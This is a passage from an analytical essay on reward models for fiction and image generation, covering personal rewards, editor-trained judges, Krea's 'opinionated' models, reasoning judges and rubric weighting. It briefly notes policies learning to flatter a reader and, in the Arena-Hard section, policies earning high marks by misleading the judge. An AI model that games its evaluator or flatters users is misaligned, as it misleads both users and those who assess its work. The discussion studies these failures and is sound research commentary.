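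One risk of a personal reward is flattery. Martin might give a high mark to a story whose hero shares his politics and wins every argument. A reward model trained on his marks can't separate his liking for the prose from his liking for the agreement, and agreement is easier for a policy to produce. Pooling many people's marks partly cancels this effect, because a story that flatters Martin will irritate somebody else, but a personal reward has nothing to offset it. The problem is worse if Martin asks for comments on his own fiction, because he is then marking how the system treats his work.

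Developers could reduce flattery by fitting the reward to Martin's verdicts on published stories and on stories written for other people. But some readers enjoy fiction that confirms their opinions, and a developer who calls this an error is imposing a standard other than the reader's. One fair test would be to point out the flattery to Martin and ask him to judge the story again. If he still likes the story, then enjoying that flattery is part of his taste.

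The other drawback is that training can give a reader a narrower range of stories than she likes. Suppose Ruth chooses spare stories over ornate ones nine times in ten, and the policy starts out writing both equally often. After training with β at 1, it writes spare and ornate stories for her in the same ratio of 9 to 1. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 3.5 billion to 1, so she would practically never receive an ornate story, even though she would choose one a tenth of the time.

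The system would then collect no new verdicts from Ruth on ornate stories, so it couldn't discover that her taste had changed. Hume describes a reader who prefers Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and such a system would still give him Ovid at fifty. To avoid this, a developer can keep β close to 1 or reserve some outputs for styles the reader has not chosen lately. Ruth will like some of those stories less, but she needs to read unfamiliar work to develop her taste through comparison and practice. A defender of personal rewards can reply that people have always chosen their own books, but they usually choose from shelves that other people have filled and can see what they are passing over.

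### Learning from editors

Developers who don't want to average tastes can adopt one standard and say whose it is. They can fine-tune a model on a single author's books, which produced the imitations that both experts and general readers tended to prefer. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used professional writers' edits instead. An edit identifies a weak phrase and offers a better one while changing little else, so it is much more informative than a judge's choice between two bad drafts.

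The dataset contained 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, each paired with an expert's edited version. Experts made about eight edits per passage, and both versions had a quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers used 1,000 pairs for training. Each pair supplied four examples: the two texts in each order, with the edited one marked as better, and each text alone with its score. ModernBERT-Large, a model that processes text but doesn't generate it, learned both to compare texts and to score them. It did better than the team's reward models built on the far larger Llama 3.1 70B.

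The team then tested the reward model on 4,729 verdicts from five datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

| Texts compared | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts | Experts | 99.8% |
| Long texts, AI against AI or human | Experts | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them | Experts | 67.3% |
| Chatbot responses | Crowd | 51.0% |

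The reward model's average of 74.3% overstates how well it judges quality. Pangram scored 100% on the first dataset just by recognising AI writing. Without that dataset, the reward model's average is 67.9%.

The model's 51.0% on crowd votes could mean that the votes are noisy or that the crowd prefers different writing. If the model is explicitly meant to apply the editors' standard, its failure to predict the crowd is not a defect. But that failure and its failure to beat guessing on StoryRMB both matter to anyone who plans to use it as a general measure of good writing.

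In a more practical test, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and rewrite faulty phrases in a draft. The system produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and the team discarded those that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers recruited through leading MFA programmes then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision, with three writers judging each set. On average, the draft ranked 2.26, the random revision 2.09 and the highest-scoring revision 1.58, where 1 is best, so selection by the reward model mattered more than revision alone.

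The writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores were more than a point apart. For gaps of half a point or less, an individual writer chose the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time, so small differences should be given little weight. The test also does not show whether long training would overoptimise against the reward model, because choosing among 20 revisions applies much less optimisation pressure.

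In a further experiment, the team built part of the literary ranking into the training data by adding 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each assigned 7.5. The retrained model gave 50 texts by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the medians for language models given prompts with little detail ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. The researchers see this as evidence that the model generalises, because the new training data included only five of the award-winning authors. The result shows that the model recognises similar prose, but it is weaker evidence that the prose is better, because the researchers had decided in advance that prizewinners deserve a 10.

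The method also assumes that an edit is always an improvement. Ruth would improve the ornate widower story by cutting comparisons, and Martin might improve the spare one by adding some. Training a reward model on both sets of edits would give it contradictory signals. Chakrabarty and colleagues count ornamental prose among the usual faults of AI writing, so their standard is closer to Ruth's. They could reply that they say whose edits they used, so Martin can collect others.

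### Krea's house taste

Krea made a similar choice for pictures. It released an image model called FLUX.1 Krea with the German company Black Forest Labs in July 2025. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* describes the model's aim as realistic pictures with fewer of the exaggerated textures typical of AI.

*The rise of opinionated models* (2025) relays Krea's argument that mixing tastes works against the goal of training. A developer can train a model to excel at high-fashion photography for one user or minimalist drawing for another, but a model trained on their merged preferences leans too weakly toward either style to please them. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's findings, reports that such mixing produces simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and a narrow range of colours. The notes also report that fewer than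 a million carefully chosen pictures were enough for this stage of training.

Krea trained FLUX.1 Krea from a version of Black Forest Labs' model that had not yet been heavily tuned, because existing open models had too little variety left. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team then deliberately caused mode collapse, narrowing the range of pictures to those it considered desirable.

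Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the result "opinionated" and claims that people preferred it to earlier open models and liked it about as much as one of the company's closed models. If that is right, the developers' taste has wide appeal. But a preference test is an odd way to measure success when the developers think pooled preferences lead to blandness. A more direct test would be to train one copy of the starting model on a single group's choices and another on a mixture of several groups' choices, then ask each group to judge both.

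People who don't share a model's house taste can use another model or describe what they want in more detail. *The rise of opinionated models* suggests that few people will write detailed prompts, because only enthusiasts and professionals put in that much work. That is a good argument for improving the default, but people who dislike Krea's default are just as unlikely to put in that work.

Krea's later model, by contrast, is meant to cover many styles. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, complain that many image systems have converged on a few default looks. Users can supply reference pictures, mix their styles and set how strongly each one counts. The general aesthetic reward still comes from the company's own annotators, whom the report describes as familiar with the model's strengths and quirks.

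The team also trained a separate language model to expand short requests into detailed ones, and it tended to settle on a single safe style. A reward for variety among the pictures prevented this, but variety soon fell whenever that reward became too small.

### Judges that write their reasons

When a judge gives reasons for its verdict, a developer can see which features it cites. The generative reward model for stories that Li and colleagues built in January 2026 matched professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size matched them on 54.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as judges without further training, matched them on 62.0% and 60.0%.

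The Bradley–Terry model was a weak point of comparison. It scored 54.1% on 500 pairs, less than two standard errors above guessing, whereas on LitBench the same type of model did better than one that wrote reasons. According to the main text, screenwriters judged more than 4,000 of the training pairs, but an appendix describes the preference data for both types of reward model as machine annotations. It is therefore unclear how much of the screenwriters' standard either model could have learned.

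The team also used each reward model to train a story writer. Because the generative model only compares stories, they picked one story at random from each group as a reference and gave each of the others +1 if the model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. If the reference is the worst story in the group, all the others get the same reward. Even so, when human evaluators compared stories for 300 new prompts, the writer trained with the generative model beat one trained the same way with the Bradley–Terry model 62.7% of the time.

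This is better evidence than test accuracy alone, because people judged the trained system's stories. But the judge's reasons could still be wrong. Gemini wrote the reasons used in the first round of training, and the second round rewarded only the final choice. The screenwriters explained their choices for the test pairs, but the accuracy figure measures only whether the judge chose the same story. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects its annotators and may miss other aesthetic or cultural perspectives.

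### Matching a model's reasons to people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, showed that two judges can reach the same verdict for very different reasons. One test compared two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second set, mainly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both made the same choice. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the emoji and formatting instead.

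To measure this, the team had GPT-5 split experts' explanations into separate reasons. The judge lists its own reasons, and another model matches them to the expert's. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the expert's, so a vague remark can't earn credit more than once. Rationale consistency is the share of the expert's reasons that the judge finds, averaged over all examples. Even the best models reached only about 0.4. Some of the shortfall may be legitimate, because two careful critics can prefer the same story for different reasons.

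Wang and colleagues then used the reasons in training:

reward = match with the expert's reasons × correct verdict

The first factor is higher when the reasons that match the expert's come early in the judge's list. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge puts three of them at the top, this factor is 0.75. If two irrelevant reasons come before those three, it falls to about 0.36. The second factor is 1 if the judge's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

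When training rewarded only the verdict, the judge's reasons became worse. Rationale consistency on creative writing fell from 0.24 to 0.17, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, this one-sided praise almost disappeared, but consistency on creative writing rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. On the general requests that resembled the training data, it rose from 0.25 to 0.37.

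The team also trained a language model against each judge. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, the model scored 69.1% with the combined reward and 62.0% with the verdict-only reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to careful checking of word limits and required elements. That explanation is plausible, but such checking has little to do with taste. Liu and colleagues' policies earned high marks on the same benchmark by misleading the judge, so the gain needs confirmation from human readers.

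The creative-writing test leaves out the hardest cases. Three annotators judged each of 350 examples, and the team removed the 143 (41%) on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. The method for splitting explanations also discards generic subjective statements. Both steps make the reasons easier to check, but as a result the test shows little about how to reward a disputed story.

On a disputed story, checking reasons would make a judge more faithful to whichever critic supplied them. Ruth could fault the ornate story for comparing every dress to a summer, and Martin could praise it for the same thing. Both would be citing real evidence from the text. A judge that learned Ruth's reasons perfectly would still get no reward on Martin's list, because its verdict would be wrong by his standard. A developer could keep the two lists separate and train a judge for each critic, which would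 make personal rewards easier to inspect.

### Where a rubric puts the dispute

In training Krea 2, Lee and colleagues used a rubric for each request, but only to check whether the picture contained what the user had asked for. They considered general aesthetic quality inherently subjective, so they used a model fitted to annotators' preferences to assess it. The rubrics therefore covered only the part of the judgment where people can most easily settle disagreements.

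A rubric for quality is different, as the widower stories show. Suppose Ruth and Martin agree to score them for restraint and for richness of imagery. They even agree that the spare story deserves 9 for restraint and 4 for imagery, and that the ornate one deserves 3 and 8. If w is the weight on restraint and 1 − w the weight on imagery, the totals are

spare = 9w + 4(1 − w)

ornate = 3w + 8(1 − w)

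The spare story wins when w is above 0.4. Ruth can choose 0.6 and Martin 0.2, and each can fully accept the other's scores and still keep their original ranking.

Giving every criterion equal weight is still a choice of weights. With two criteria, w is 0.5 and the spare story wins by 6.5 to 5.5. But if the developer splits imagery into "sensory detail" and "original comparisons" to make the rubric more precise, and each story gets its imagery score on both, restraint counts for only a third. The ornate story then wins by about 6.3 to 5.7, a reversal the developer may not have intended.

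Leaving a criterion out of a reward is the same as giving that criterion a weight of zero. Lee and colleagues found that training only for aesthetics and fidelity to the request could produce attractive pictures with extra fingers or malformed limbs, which general-purpose judges often missed. They added a separate reward model to detect such faults. This omission was easy to repair because almost everyone agrees that an accidental sixth finger is a fault. Readers disagree about whether emotional restraint makes fiction better, so adding it to a rubric would favor one side of that dispute.

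A rubric can still make a dispute easier to resolve. If Martin had given the ornate story a low score for coherence because he missed a sentence, Ruth could show him the sentence. If they agree on every score, they know they disagree only about the weights, and a developer can let each reader set w. But this works only if the criteria can express what the readers think. Martin considers the spare story's restraint an affectation, so for him a high score for restraint should count against the story. If the rubric treats every criterion as a virtue, he can only set the weight for restraint to zero.
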